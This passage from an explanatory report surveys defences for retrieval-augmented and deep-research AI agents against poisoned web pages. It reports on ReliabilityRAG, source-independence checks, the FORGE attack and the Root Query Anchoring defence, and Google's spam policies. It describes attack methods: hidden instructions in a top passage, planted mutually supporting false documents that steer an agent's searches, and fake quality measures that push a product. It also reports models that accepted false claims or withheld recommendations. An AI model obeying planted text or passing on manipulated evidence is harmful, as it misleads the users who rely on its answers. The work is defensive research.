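In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the model again answers from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked pages if there is a tie, and gives the model those pages in full instead of reducing them to keywords.

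They tested GPT-4o-mini with ten passages and replaced the top one with text containing hidden instructions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions and a quality score out of 100 for short biographies:

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| Astute RAG | 59.0% | 58.0% | 59.1 | 54.2 |
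| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

RobustRAG lost 20 points on biographies even without an attack, probably because a list of keywords leaves out most of what belongs in a biography. ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false facts. These false facts matter more now that newer models mostly ignore hidden instructions.

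The mathematical guarantee assumes that the manipulator controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the second model usually detects when a planted page contradicts an honest one. A page that adds a new false claim without contradicting the others might go undetected.

### Should a system trust reputable sites more?

Search rank is one measure of reputation, since search engines have spent decades trying to demote spam. For longer lists of results, ReliabilityRAG samples pages using weights that fall by 10% at each rank, so the first result has about 175 times the weight of the fiftieth. On Natural Questions, replacing the fiftieth page left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at 68.6%, but replacing the first lowered it to 60.8%.

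This protection fails if the manipulator adds a comment to a page that already ranks highly, as in the Cornell Tech study. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, makes the same objection to any score based on a publisher's authority, because someone who edits a trusted site benefits from its reputation. Blocking sites where users can add content would also remove honest first-hand accounts.

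A less drastic approach is to judge how far to trust each page for the question being asked. A manufacturer's website is a good source for the weight of its vacuum cleaner but a poor one for whether to buy it. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes four options: use the page normally, use it with a note about the publisher's interest, exclude it, or send it for review. This would let a system use accurate information even when the publisher has an interest in the answer. The paper tests the scheme on 200 real web addresses and 400 constructed scenarios, but no model wrote answers from the selected pages, so the effect on answers is unknown.

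### Are the sources independent?

Counting votes assumes that each page is separate evidence. If a false answer loses 5 to 4 and one person wrote all four pages supporting it, the fair count is 5 to 1. If a fifth page by that person displaces one of the other five, the false answer wins 5 to 4, although it still has only one source.

Even honest pages often share a source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, which the models couldn't check from memory, and asked whether the claims were true. The figures show how often the models accepted them:

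| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies from one source should be about as convincing. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note must have made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims too.

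Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% when the reports were copies, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewriting also added invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but by 10 for Llama 3.2.

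Finding the copies is the hard part. A test of text similarity detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checks whether the later report mentions any new names, detected most of the reworded articles but only 17% of the ordinary news reports that shared a source with another report.

A model could instead trace each claim back to its origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading prompt that groups the pages an agent cites by "evidence root", the original source of support for the main claim, and requires at least two different roots. A newspaper article and a blog post based on the same press release would fail. But three planted pages that each describe a different invented trial would appear to have three roots. Metales and colleagues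 also leave open the problem of sources that secretly coordinate without copying each other.

### Keeping an agent on the original question

A research agent chooses new questions partly from what it has already read, so an early false page can change what it looks for next. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested an attack that exploits this weakness with several false documents that support one another and draw the agent into lines of research where it will find more of them. The researchers scored each report by the share of its claims that matched the planted documents, giving more weight to claims that shape how a reader sees the whole subject.

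To find out how much the agent's choice of questions mattered, they reused its research plans with different numbers of planted documents. The scores, averaged over 25 research topics, were:

| Research plan | One planted document available | Five available |
|---|---|---|
| Made with one planted document present | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Made with five present | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Extra planted documents had no effect unless the agent's questions led to them. The researchers' defence, Root Query Anchoring, therefore repeats the user's original question in the instructions whenever the agent draws conclusions from its reading or plans new questions. On ten topics, this lowered the manipulation score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Retrieving more documents lowered it to 23.9%, and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability lowered it to 29.3%.

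Anchoring also raised the report quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, probably by keeping the reports on topic. These tests included planted documents, so they don't show whether anchoring makes an ordinary investigation too narrow. They also covered only ten topics and used simulated retrieval. Pan and colleagues note that documents written to match the original question closely could still get through.

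### What do the defences cost when nobody is attacking?

Luo and colleagues compared four defences both with and without an attack. They created a small collection of web pages about invented products in 20 categories, such as robot vacuums, in which one product was clearly the best. The manipulator's pages promoted a made-up quality measure on which the third-best product scored well. Two recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then researched which product to buy:

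| Defence | Chose the best product, no attack | Chose the best product, attacked | Chose the manipulator's product, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Detect hidden instructions | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Drop follow-up searches that stray from the question | 100% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Tell the model to verify claims | 86.2% | 66.2% | 8.8% |
| Mark evidence that stems from a single site | 100% | 78.1% | 15.0% |

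Detecting instructions didn't help because the planted pages contained no instructions, and it used 69% more tokens. Dropping off-topic searches reduced how often the agents looked up the false measure, but they often found the planted pages with their first searches anyway. This defence used a similarity threshold, while FORGE tested repeating the question, so the result doesn't contradict that study. It shows that a manipulator can succeed without leading the agent off topic.

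Telling the models to verify claims more than halved the manipulator's success, largely because they more often recommended nothing. They gave no recommendation in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. By the decision rule with L = 3, this instruction is worthwhile only when manipulators target more than about 30% of questions, so it would suit a subject with many fake products better than general use.

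Luo and colleagues designed their own defence, which marks evidence that comes from only one site. It did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it helped less. When the manipulator mentioned the false measure on a second site, the defence lowered the manipulator's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

Nobody knows how well these defences would work in commercial research products. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 14 tested a defence and 11 used the live web, but none followed planted evidence to the final report of a commercial deep research product. Companies could allow such tests by providing closed copies of their systems.

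### What search companies do

Search companies can lower q for many users at once. Google's spam policies prohibit attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search engine. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added this clarification on May 15, 2026, and it extends existing rules without creating new ones. The policy doesn't directly protect a chatbot that relies on a different search engine.

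Enforcement is harder when the false text is a comment on a genuine page, because removing the page would also remove the honest comments. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell Tech study as evidence of this difficulty. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October Google widened its guidelines to cover a new category of spam in user-generated content.

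*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis of lists in which a company ranks its own product first. Citations of such lists in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, fell by 38%, and 83% of the AI answers that did cite one left out the company that had published it. These lists are biased but not necessarily false, and a fall in citations doesn't measure how many answers became more accurate.
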